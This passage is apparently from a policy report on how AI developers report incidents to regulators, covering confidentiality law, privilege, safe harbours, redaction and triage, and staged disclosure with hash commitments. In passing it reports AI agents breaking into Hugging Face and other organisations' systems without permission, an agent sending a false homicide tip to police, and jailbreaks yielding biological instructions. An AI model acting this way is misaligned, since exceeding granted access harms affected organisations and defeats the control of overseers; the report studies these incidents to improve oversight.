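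Most of what the tabling revealed about the government's response came from officials' own messages. Exemptions for incident reports may not cover such messages, even if they repeat a report's contents. Illinois exempts "derivative documents" that auditors prepare but doesn't mention officials' emails about an incident report. US law does no more to keep this information from legislators. FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, and SB 53 expressly lets officials send reports to the state legislature.

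The tabling also benefited the public by letting Australians see how long OpenAI and their own government had taken. A developer should therefore write the notice assuming it may become public, and keep the user's words and any technical detail in the evidence file.

### Onward sharing

California officials must weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before they send an incident report elsewhere in state or federal government. They don't have to notify the developer or get its consent. The Illinois rule is nearly identical.

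New York gives officials more freedom. Under the text in New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), they may send a report to any other governmental entity, and they may consider the risk to trade secrets but do not have to. They must consider sending the report to the attorney general where appropriate. The law expressly keeps the report exempt from New York's records law after the transfer. California's law has no equivalent sentence, although its exemption probably still covers a report that moves between state agencies.

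Neither state can control what happens to a copy held by a federal agency, where FOIA applies. All three states also allow developers to comply by following federal reporting rules that the state has designated as equivalent. In California, a developer that did so might send its report only to a federal agency, and would then have only federal protection. New York would still require a copy of the report.

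Article 78 does not restrict European authorities' power to exchange information or issue warnings, or remove duties to provide information under national criminal law. The Commission and member states may also send confidential information to regulators outside the EU with which they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. These exceptions are necessary because the AI Office must be able to warn, for example, a national health agency in an emergency. But they also mean that when a developer sends the AI Office a file, the office may pass it on to other authorities.

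#### Limiting recipients by contract

Private recipients can accept stricter limits than these laws impose. The 2025 agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum lets them use the information they receive for only nine purposes:

- detecting threats and building intelligence about attackers
- correcting known safety gaps when developing models
- preparing plans for responding to incidents
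- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring for misuse and unusual behaviour
- finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems

A member that received a jailbreak from a rival could use it to test its own models. It could not use the rival's weakness in a sales pitch or to train a more capable model, because neither is on the list of permitted uses. This limit may be hard to enforce. For example, training data that corrects a safety gap might also improve a model in other ways, and the rival that shared the information would have trouble proving it.

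The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no examples. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how companies implemented and used the agreement were unclear. A contract binds only the companies that signed it, so it can't stop a court or regulator from ordering a member to hand over what it received. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments.

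### Use in enforcement and lawsuits

None of the three state laws stops officials from using a developer's report against the developer. In Illinois, the developer must send the report to the attorney general, the only official who can seek the law's penalties for safety violations, such as failing to report an incident. The law doesn't let private citizens sue over violations, but someone suing for negligence could still ask the developer for its copy of the report. US evidence rules generally allow a party to use its opponent's statements, and a public records exemption doesn't by itself prevent a court from ordering disclosure.

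The AI Office can also act on the reports it receives. It opened an investigation after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, and the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 78 would require officials to protect trade secrets during such an investigation but wouldn't prevent a fine.

US developers faced the same problem in October 2026. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that the demands covered incidents in which AI agents had entered corporate and government systems without permission. The FTC also wanted marketing materials and privacy policies, which it could compare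 with those incidents. Two days later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published the practices in which they ask developers to volunteer information about such incidents.

After seeking documents, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency also planned to subpoena third parties. Those could include organisations that had received an alert, so sending a copy to an affected business gives investigators another place to obtain it.

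The FTC's demands show that protecting a report doesn't protect the underlying facts. Even if a law had barred the FTC from using the companies' reports to other agencies, the FTC could still have asked for the logs and internal messages behind them. FOIA exempts material that the FTC obtains by subpoena, so the public may never see it, but the FTC can use it in a case against the company.

#### Stronger protection for cyber reports

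The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 sets much stricter limits on how shared information is used. Government agencies may use cyber threat information that companies share under the Act only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems and responding to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. The U.S. Code bars federal, state and local governments from using this information to regulate a company's lawful activities, although the information may inform new cybersecurity regulations. Courts must also dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing the information in accordance with the Act.

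The Act blocks lawsuits over sharing a report, but a hospital could still sue an AI developer over the break-in that the developer reported. The Act also permits using reports to prosecute computer fraud, so a report that the developer's agent had hacked someone could in principle support a criminal case. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent if nobody had told the agent to break in.

A 2022 federal law protects companies from some legal risks in court when they report cyber incidents to CISA. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, the law exempts these reports from FOIA and preserves privilege. It also prevents litigants from using a report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence, though they can still obtain the ordinary logs. An AI incident law could copy this rule, which lets a company write candidly to the government without hiding what happened from victims.

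### Loss of legal privilege

In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. A transcript that a monitor saved automatically doesn't become privileged when the developer later gives it to a lawyer, but the lawyer's memo on whether the company was negligent is usually privileged.

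Giving the memo to a government agency normally waives the privilege against everyone else. Some companies have argued for "selective waiver", under which they could show a document to investigators and still withhold it from people suing them. One federal appeals court accepted this in 1978, but most others that have considered it have rejected it. Under Rule 502 of the federal evidence rules, disclosing one document to a federal agency doesn't usually waive privilege for every other document on the subject.

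Under the 2015 Act, sharing cyber threat information with the federal government doesn't waive any privilege or trade secret protection. The state AI laws have no such clause. National Law Review notes that the federal practices for AI control incidents don't address privilege either, and advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate.

Involving lawyers may not be enough to protect a report from disclosure. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to give people suing it a technical report that its outside lawyers had commissioned. The court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. A court could reach the same conclusion about an AI developer, because the federal practices call for an after-action report following every control incident. A developer is safer if it keeps a factual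 account, which it expects to disclose, separate from the lawyers' assessment of who is to blame.

In the EU, a developer's internal legal advice may have even less protection. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice held that communications with a company's in-house lawyers are not privileged in the Commission's competition investigations. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the same rule could well apply to its investigations.

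### Whether the 2015 Act covers AI incidents

The 2015 Act is in force as of 5 December 2026 but will expire after 11 December unless Congress extends it. It lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025, and again for several days from the end of January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The latest extension was part of a stopgap funding law. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that one obstacle to a longer renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who wants to address free speech concerns.

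Two bills could keep the Act in force. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a provision in the House's annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In early November, the Senate was still at an impasse over its own version. Congress is also negotiating another stopgap, which would last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. It is uncertain whether that stopgap will include the Act. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected after it expires, so the risk is mainly to alerts sent while the Act is not in force.

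A break-in by an AI agent probably falls within the Act. The U.S. Code defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm a system's security, availability, confidentiality or integrity. The definition does not require a human attacker or a malicious motive. The Act protects information "necessary to describe or identify" such things as a flaw, the method of exploiting it or the harm it caused, and allows companies to share this information despite other laws. After removing personal information unrelated to the threat, a developer could therefore probably give a hacked business the prompt that contained the attack, even though the Stored Communications Act might otherwise forbid it.

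Many AI incidents don't involve computer security. National Law Review lists the federal practices' examples of control incidents, including unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outsiders and misuse of physical machinery. The false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police was an unauthorised message, and the police found no intrusion, so the Act probably wouldn't have protected an alert about it. A jailbreak that only produces biological instructions also fits the Act poorly. It defeats a safeguard on the model, but that safeguard doesn't protect a computer system from harm, and the Act excludes actions that solely breach a consumer product's terms of service.

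Even when a hack is genuine, the law may cover only part of the report. A description of the exploited flaw is clearly cyber threat information. But NIST and the NSA also want an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and an account of how its training led it to ignore its instructions may go beyond what is necessary to describe the threat.

To be protected from lawsuits, a company that shares by email, web form or automated feed must also generally use the Department of Homeland Security's process. Follow-up messages and reports to the company's own federal regulator are exempt from this requirement. The president may designate another agency to run a similar process, but not the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A developer that emails its first report directly to NIST and the NSA may therefore lose this protection, even if the content qualifies.

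Renewing the Act would keep this protection for cyber alerts. The Treasury's AI security clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, also depends on this protection. To cover the example alert, Congress would have to extend the Act to dangerous AI behaviour in general or write a separate law.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use information reported in good faith against the reporter in specified ways. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from an AI policy institute, suggests protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. It combines them with stricter duties to report near misses, preserve data, allow independent investigations of serious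 incidents and fix the failures.

The case for safe harbours is that a developer may have more to lose by reporting an event than by staying silent. In Illinois, a large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A candid report could expose it to lawsuits costing far more, so its lawyers may decide that a doubtful event falls below the reporting threshold. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet that state's threshold. Companies have the most discretion over less serious events, which are also the ones that might reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

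The main objection to safe harbours is that they shield negligence. A developer could give an agent live internet access without adequate monitoring and, if the agent broke into something, escape punishment by filing a report. The victims would suffer the harm without having had any say in the arrangement. Supporters can reply that a safe harbour can exclude deliberate or repeated conduct, as the one in aviation already does.

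In the United States, pilots can send safety reports to NASA, which removes their identities and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration may not use these reports for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the agency learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it but will waive the penalty when the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

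These conditions are harder to apply to a company. Regulators could treat the incidents that OpenAI reported to more than 100 organisations as separate failures or as a single failure, the faulty training setup that caused them all. If the law excluded repeated conduct, OpenAI would lose its protection on the first view but might keep it on the second. A single act of gross carelessness would also remain protected unless the law excluded it separately. A deadline is easier to apply. For example, OpenAI took 29 days to report the Medicare breach, so it would have missed a ten-day limit.

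The scope of the safe harbour may matter more than these exclusions. It could stop a regulator from quoting the report in a penalty case, rule out any penalty for the event, or stop victims from suing. Blocking victims' lawsuits is the hardest to justify, because better information for regulators doesn't compensate a hospital for a damaged network. Protecting only the report does little harm to victims, but it may not reassure developers, because a regulator that knows about an incident can demand the logs and build a case without the report.

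Waiving regulatory penalties for promptly reported near misses seems the best place to start, because near misses by definition cause little harm to compensate. Regulators could then check whether developers report more events, or report them sooner, before extending the waiver to incidents that hurt someone.

### The example alert in California, Brussels and Washington

Suppose the developer removes the protocol, the user's identity and the detector's threshold from a notice. It then sends the same notice to California's Office of Emergency Services, the AI Office in Brussels and the US federal office that deals with biological threats.

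| Protection | California | Brussels | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Doubtful under SB 53, because the event is not a critical safety incident | Article 78 | Exemption 4 for business information, and other exemptions for privacy |
| Onward sharing | Weak | Weak, but other authorities applying the Act must also keep it confidential | Weak, unless the office agrees to limits |
| Use against the developer | None | None | None, because the 2015 Act does not cover it |
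| Privilege | None if the notice includes legal advice | None, and advice from in-house lawyers is especially exposed | None if the notice includes legal advice |

Brussels offers the best protection against publication, because Article 78 covers information that officials obtain in their work, whether or not the incident was serious. In California, the developer would have a stronger claim to secrecy if the conversation had led to a catastrophe. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the state office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The developer gains little by sending this notice to California unless it wants the state to alert someone else.

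In Washington, the developer should ask the office to confirm in writing that it will treat the notice as confidential, and should mark the business information. A lawyer should check the wording, and the notice should leave out any opinion on whether the company was at fault. If the user had also asked the model to hack a laboratory supplier's ordering system, the developer could report that part separately through the Department of Homeland Security. The 2015 Act would probably protect the cyber report if the developer sent it by 11 December, but not the biological one.

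## How redaction affects the recipient's ability to triage

The receiving office sees the example alert without the user's name, the detector's threshold or the protocol. Its staff still have to decide quickly whether to investigate, pass the alert to another agency or close the case. Each redaction protects someone, but it may also remove a fact the staff need to decide. Researchers don't appear to have measured this effect for AI alerts, so most of the evidence comes from older systems in which officials sort large numbers of incomplete reports.

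### The questions triage must answer

| Question | Facts that answer it | Redaction that removes the answer | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | The flagged turns, a reviewer's conclusion, logs from the affected system | Replacing the transcript with a summary | Who read the conversation, and how often similar alerts prove correct |
| How severe is it? | What the model produced or did, and whom it harmed | Removing hazardous output | An expert's verdict on the output |
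| How urgent is it? | Time of the last event, the user's stated plans, whether the agent or account is still active | Removing dates or the turns about plans | Hours since the last event, and any deadline the user mentioned |
| Is it a duplicate? | Account details, distinctive wording, earlier case numbers | Using new pseudonyms in every alert | A reference to the sender's earlier alerts about the same account |
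| Who can act? | The user's location, the affected organisation, the product involved | Removing places and organisations | The country and region, or the type of organisation |

The police rarely need a detector's threshold to triage an alert, so removing it usually makes little difference. Removing a location hinders triage much more, because an office that can't tell which police force is responsible may have to investigate before it can forward the alert.

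Redaction can make duplicate alerts harder to recognize. Using a new pseudonym in each alert protects the user's privacy, but the recipient cannot tell that five alerts concern the same person and may open five investigations.

The developer could instead compute a code from the account's email address and a secret key, and include the code in every alert about that account. The same address produces the same code, so the recipient can match the alerts without learning the address. Without a secret key, anyone could run a list of known addresses through the same formula and look for a match. The developer should use a different key for each recipient, so that two agencies can't combine their files without the developer's help.

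This method has two weaknesses. Two developers with different keys will produce different codes for the same person, so the recipient won't notice that a user banned by one company has moved to another. The codes also match only when the addresses are identical, so if a banned user opens a new account with one extra digit in the address, the two codes would look unrelated, though a person comparing the addresses would probably notice the similarity.

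### Missed cases and extra work

Suppose an office receives 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are real. With full evidence, its analysts escalate 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones for investigation. With redacted evidence, they escalate 70% of the real alerts and 20% of the false ones. These invented rates illustrate how the two kinds of error combine.

| | Full evidence | Redacted evidence |
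|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated | 18 | 14 |
| False alerts escalated | 49 | 196 |
| Total escalated | 67 | 210 |
| Share of escalated alerts that are real | 27% | 7% |
| Real alerts missed | 2 | 6 |

Redaction makes the office miss four more real cases while giving it three times as many alerts to investigate. If each investigation takes two hours, redaction raises the total time from 134 hours to 420, and the time per real case found from about 7 hours to 30.

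Most of the extra work comes from false alerts, because they outnumber real ones 49 to 1. If redaction only lowered the share of real alerts that analysts escalated, they would escalate 63 alerts in total, slightly fewer than before. If it only raised the share of false alerts they escalated, the total would be 214. Each percentage point added to that share means about ten more investigations.

The office may not have 420 hours. If it still had time for only 67 investigations and chose them at random from the 210, it would expect to find four or five of the 20 real cases, compared with 18 when it had full evidence. Analysts would presumably do better than chance by starting with the most alarming alerts. Even so, an office without enough staff for the extra investigations can miss real cases, so a developer can't assume that a cautious recipient will make up for missing evidence by investigating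 everything.

### Evidence from child-abuse reports

The CyberTipline is the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material. Online companies send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards them to police in the United States and abroad. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people who work with these reports, including police officers, company staff, NCMEC employees, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

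Their main finding was that police often can't tell which reports matter. Two reports might each describe a person uploading a single image, but investigating one leads nowhere while investigating the other uncovers a child being abused. The officer couldn't have known from the reports which to pursue. One single-image report led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. Officers can't investigate every report, because one detective may be responsible for 2,000 a year. Estimates of the share of US reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%.

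The interviews in Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* also suggest that police can act on a report more easily if it includes information about the offender and the victim, the time of the incident, and the file or chat itself rather than only a hash. The IP address from which the user uploaded the file is especially useful for finding the offender. Many companies leave the form's time zone field blank because they don't realise that police consider it critical.

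Companies often leave out the location of the offence. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* found that more than 10% of the technology industry's reports that year had too little information to show where the offence took place. At Grindr, a dating service that sent 111,334 reports, the share with a location fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). NCMEC named 12 companies, including the AI businesses Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI, that each left this information out of more than half of their reports.

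Duplicates are also common. Belgium's federal police received more than 500 reports about one offender within five months. A company may file a new report each time a user tries to upload the same file, and if the user hides their location, the reports may go to different police forces. An AI monitor that sent an alert for every suspicious turn could similarly produce many duplicates from a single conversation.

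*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes how a detective might spend half an hour on a report before noticing that the username differs by one digit from a name in an earlier case. At the time, NCMEC's automatic system linked only identical entries. If email addresses were replaced with codes, recipients could likewise match only identical addresses.

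Most of these gaps don't come from redaction. Grossman and colleagues blame companies' reluctance to assign engineers to the reporting system, high staff turnover and a lack of written guidance. NCMEC avoids telling companies exactly what to report, because a court might then treat them as government agents. Companies can often report better when somebody presses them. After the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman questioned eight companies in 2026, NCMEC wrote that all of them had significantly improved their reporting, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

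A police officer faces much the same problem whether a company removed a location or never recorded it, so the study is relevant to redacted AI alerts. But it can't show how many real cases an AI regulator would miss, because the researchers asked people about their experiences rather than giving officers complete and incomplete versions of the same reports. Companies that agreed to an interview were also more likely to take reporting seriously. AI alerts can rarely be based on matches with known images, as many CyberTipline reports are.

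#### Amazon's million reports

Amazon's reports are closer to an automated AI alert. In 2025 the company scanned public web data for known abuse images before training its models on it, and its system reported each possible match to NCMEC. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reports that Amazon said it had no details about the data's source that could help investigators. NCMEC said the reports contained no actionable information about an offender or victim.

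Almost all of the reports were also false alarms. In a letter to the Senate, Amazon (2026) wrote that its system had flagged 1,098,047 items, of which human reviewers later confirmed 4,376. Amazon withdrew the other 99.6%. It gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images and added filters to reduce future errors.

About 4 in every 1,000 of Amazon's reports were real, compared with 20 in the invented example. At that rate, analysts with full evidence who escalated 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones would escalate about 53 alerts per 1,000, three or four of them real. With the error rates for redacted evidence, they would escalate about 202, about three of them real. A developer whose monitor produces this many false alarms can help the recipient more by reviewing alerts before sending them than by adding detail to each one.

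Other AI-related reports have similar gaps. NCMEC's *Generative AI* counts more than 400,000 such reports for 2025, probably excluding those Amazon withdrew. In more than 200,000 of them, the sender indicated that AI was involved but gave too little information to show how. An AI regulator would struggle to use such a report because it couldn't tell whether a model had produced the material, refused to produce it or only received it from a user.

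### When removing text helps

A recipient can also receive too much text. Suppose an analyst needs 12 minutes to read all 40 turns of a conversation and 4 minutes to read the 12 turns that matter. For 1,000 such alerts, sending only those 12 turns would save about 133 hours, almost enough time to investigate the 67 alerts that the analysts escalate when they have full evidence. Removing unrelated text may also improve their decisions, since an alarming but irrelevant remark can make a false alert look real.

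It is hard to know what is irrelevant. An investigator outside the United States told Grossman and colleagues about images that arrived without the surrounding messages. If the sender had written "I am going to do this to your sports team", the image was probably a tasteless joke, but if the sender had written the same about a child, the police would need to act quickly. The image might be illegal in both cases, but the preceding message determines the report's urgency. In an AI transcript, an early remark that the user is writing a novel, or has just lost a job, could matter as much.

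Before cutting a passage, the developer should check whether it would change the answer to any of the triage questions, including in the user's favour. The developer can cut a diagnosis that has nothing to do with the request, but should keep a sentence that offers an innocent explanation, even if the reviewer doesn't believe it.

Sometimes a conclusion is more useful than the data behind it. One company listed the dates of password changes in every report. A police officer took several changes close together as a sign that someone had hacked the account, but still felt he had to investigate its original owner. He said he could have given such cases a lower priority if the company had written that it suspected a hack.

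Companies disagree about whether to include their own judgements in reports. An employee at one company told Grossman and colleagues that reports should contain as little interpretation as possible, because a mistake could later damage a prosecution. Another company adds detailed notes to its most important reports and repeatedly asks the police to verify its conclusions. Police find those reports exceptionally helpful. An AI developer could also include its judgements, clearly labelled and kept separate from the facts.

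Priority labels help only if senders use them sparingly. Several officers said they drop everything when a company marks a report as high priority, only to find that the offender is in another country and they can do little beyond supporting the victim. Some suspected companies of using the label to shift the blame if something went wrong. An AI developer that fears lawsuits has the same incentive, so it should explain why it marks an alert as urgent.

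### Evidence from automated cyber warnings

Since 2016, CISA has run a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing. It distributes technical signs of attacks, such as the internet addresses that hackers use, in a form that security software can read. CISA's analysts first remove personal information that is unrelated to the threat. Some warnings come from classified sources, and their background may stay secret even after CISA declassifies them.

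The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) has audited this service several times. For *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), DHS OIG asked ten federal agencies and seven private organisations about the warnings they received. Eleven of the 17 said the warnings lacked the context needed to choose a response, and six had to add information from other sources. Five found the service effective or helpful.

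*Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (DHS OIG, 2022), which drew on interviews with eight participants, found that most of the warnings still had too little context. Many didn't explain why an address was dangerous or whether the threat was still current. Some were false alarms, which could lead participants to block harmless addresses and to trust later warnings less.

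The 2020 audit cites the small number of organisations contributing information, delays in technical standards and a shortage of staff. The 2022 audit adds that the system had few fields for context and that some of those were restricted or optional. Neither audit cites the removal of classified background as a cause. Redaction may have contributed, but neither audit compared the warnings before and after CISA's analysts edited them.

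DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports more mixed results. The number of warnings rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, mainly because one company joined and supplied most of them. The number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 105, which the auditors linked to weak recruitment. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and the ten that replied found the service useful, but dissatisfied organisations may have left or not replied.

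These samples are small, and the audits record opinions rather than attacks prevented. SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, criticised an audit of the service for not measuring its effect on threats. It also noted that the auditors may have looked only at automated warnings and not at CISA's more detailed ones. For AI alerts, the audits mainly suggest that a monitor shouldn't send only a score and a category. A recipient would probably have the same trouble with these as with an unexplained internet address.

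### Evidence from drug-safety reports

Drug regulators have long dealt with duplicates in anonymised records. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same harmful reaction, but senders often mask the patient's initials or date of birth, details that would help regulators match the reports. If regulators miss the duplicates, they can count one patient as three and overestimate the drug's danger.

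*Duplicate Detection in Adverse Drug Reaction Surveillance* (Norén, Orre and colleagues, 2007) tested a statistical method for finding duplicates in the World Health Organization's database, which receives reports after national authorities have anonymised them. The method compares the details that remain, such as age, sex, drugs, reactions and dates. A match on a rare detail counts for more than one on a common detail, because two unrelated reports are unlikely to share a rare detail. In one test, the method found 63% of the duplicates, and 71% of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates.

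Without names, a recipient of AI alerts could therefore find many duplicates but would also miss many. The study doesn't show how much of the problem came from anonymisation, because it didn't test the same reports with the patients' identities included. Applying the method to AI alerts would also create a privacy problem, because the rare details that best link two alerts to the same user, such as the freezer failure in the example transcript, also make that user easiest to identify.

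### Evidence from AI incidents

No published experiment appears to have given analysts full and redacted versions of the same AI incident reports. The more than 400 participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents identified a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST has set no deadlines for the guidance it plans to write, according to MeriTalk.

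Researchers could test how redaction affects triage by collecting old alerts whose outcomes are known, removing the sensitive details from a copy of each, and randomly assigning analysts to one version or the other. They would compare how many real and false alerts each group escalated, and how long the decisions took. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70% in the share of real alerts escalated, each group would need about 60 real alerts. Developers may not have that many confirmed cases of the most serious kinds, but they could add realistic invented ones.

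#### The EU's information requests

The closest real case concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Anthropic models that gained access to three organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. The Office judged the documents insufficient and formally requested more information, according to Euronews reporting summarised by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*.

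Sources differ on when this happened. Mondaq dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 29 August 2026 and notes that the Commission hasn't officially named the recipients. Bloomberg reports that the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October. Both dates may be right if the August requests covered leading developers' general safety practices and the October ones covered these incidents. On 9 October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the first requests had already gone to developers of the most advanced models.

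The investigation hasn't yet become a formal proceeding. In the latest report, Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open proceedings against both companies by January. The Commission would only confirm that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

None of these reports attributes the gaps in the original documents to redaction. The companies may have left out facts, not known them, or answered different questions from the ones the Office cared about. One of the Commission's questions was whether the incidents had affected any organisations in the EU. This is a basic question in triage because the answer helps to determine who can act. A developer can often answer it without naming the organisations.

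A regulator with legal powers can obtain missing information, but this may take weeks or months. Under the AI Act, the Commission must state in each request what it needs, why and by when, and it can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. Most other recipients have no such power. Services Australia could at least confirm the flaw in the Medicare site by checking its own system, but an agency warned about a user's private conversation would have no system to check.

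### What the example notice leaves out

The notice in the example alert, case 0147, contained no protocol and no personal details, but it also left several triage questions partly unanswered.

| Question | What the notice contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | One reviewer's opinion of the instructions | Whether the reviewer read the whole conversation |
| How severe is it? | A restricted agent and mostly correct instructions | Nothing essential for a first decision |
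| How urgent is it? | A belief that lives are in danger | The reason for that belief, and when the user was last active |
| Is it a duplicate? | A new case number | Whether the developer has reported this account before |
| Who can act? | Permission to share the notice with the FBI | Where the user is |

The developer could fill these gaps in a few sentences:

> The reviewer read all 40 turns. The user named a date four days from now. The last message came at 14:10 UTC today, and we have since suspended the account. Recent logins came from Ohio. We have sent no earlier alert about this account.

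The new sentences reveal nothing about the protocol or the detector. Knowing that the user is in Ohio narrows the search to about 12 million people, which is a small loss of privacy. It also lets the duty officer work out which FBI offices to call. The date is more sensitive because it comes from the user's own words, but without it the officer can't tell whether the case can wait until Monday.

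## Releasing evidence in stages

The extra sentences in the example alert gave the duty officer what the first notice lacked, without exposing the protocol. Developers can plan for exchanges like this through staged disclosure. They send a notice first, then release the evidence file in steps as the recipient shows need and authority.

### The four stages

The table gives one workable version. The times are suggestions for a serious alert that is not an emergency.

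| Stage | What the recipient gets | Who authorises it at the developer | What the recipient must provide | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | What kind of event happened and how urgent it is, with no sensitive content | The security officer on duty | A working contact | Within an hour |
| 2. Redacted summary | Answers to the triage questions, and redacted extracts if the law allows them | The security officer and a lawyer | The name of the official in charge, who accepts the limits on sharing | Within a day |
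| 3. Supervised access | A chance for named specialists to read the evidence file without taking a copy | The head of the legal department | A specific question that the summary can't answer | Within three working days |
| 4. Full transfer | Copies of the parts the recipient needs | A senior executive | Legal authority and a plan for storing the file | By the date in the order or agreement |

The security officer can send the notice without anyone else's approval, because waiting for managers is a common cause of delay. A lawyer joins at the second stage because even a summary can count as the contents of a communication under the Stored Communications Act. The last stage needs the most senior approval because the developer can't take back a copy once it's sent.

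Many cases will end once analysts have read the summary. In the invented example of 1,000 alerts, analysts with full evidence escalated 67. If summaries let them sort the alerts equally well, they would ask for 67 evidence files, and the other 933 files would stay with the developers.

In an emergency, the developer should skip stages only for the facts that could prevent the harm. If a user seems about to kill someone, the police need the user's name and location in the first call. The classifier's threshold and the protocol can wait for later stages.

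A developer may have a good reason to refuse a request, such as a law that forbids it to hand over a conversation without a warrant. It should explain the refusal in writing within a fixed time, such as one working day, and the recipient should treat silence as a refusal. The recipient's next step depends on its powers. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, a US government body can require the developer to preserve records for 90 days, and for another 90 on a renewed request, while it seeks a warrant or other order. The AI Office can make a formal request backed by fines. NIST's practices are voluntary, so it would have to involve an agency with stronger powers. These powers help only if the developer sends the notice or someone else discovers the event.

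### A staged disclosure in December 2026

A recent disclosure followed a similar order, although it concerned flaws found by AI models rather than misconduct by them. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, three US agencies issued a public warning that named neither the companies nor the affected algorithms (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The companies acknowledged their role on 5 December but will not publish their methods.

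The British agency's confirmation gave the public some reason to believe a warning it couldn't check. But the warning was confusing because Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography days earlier, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government. Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies meant that research. Three days later, the companies said that the warning and the research were unrelated. A notice with little detail should at least rule out the most likely misreading.

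### Committing to evidence before releasing it

A recipient that waits days for the evidence may worry that the developer will change it in the meantime. The developer can address this with a commitment, which fixes the content of a field without revealing it:

1. For each field m, the developer's software picks a long random value r.
2. It joins the two and computes their hash, c = H(r ‖ m), where H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means "joined to".
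3. The developer sends the list of hashes with the notice and keeps the fields and random values.
4. When it releases a field, it also sends that field's random value. The recipient computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the notice.

If someone has changed even one character of the field, the hashes won't match. Finding a different field and random value that produce the same hash would take an impractical amount of computing.

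The random value prevents guessing. A classifier score with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00. If the developer sent a hash of the score alone, the recipient could hash all 101 in a fraction of a second and see that 0.93 matched. The same attack would work on a name from a staff list or a yes-or-no answer. With a 256-bit random value, the recipient would also have to guess one of 2^256 possibilities. Each field needs its own random value, because a recipient that learned a shared value could use it to guess the fields that were still secret.

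Commitments make silent changes detectable. OpenAI updated its public account of the Hugging Face incident, for example to report limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that silently changing the claims would be a failure of public reporting, but that updates like these are not.

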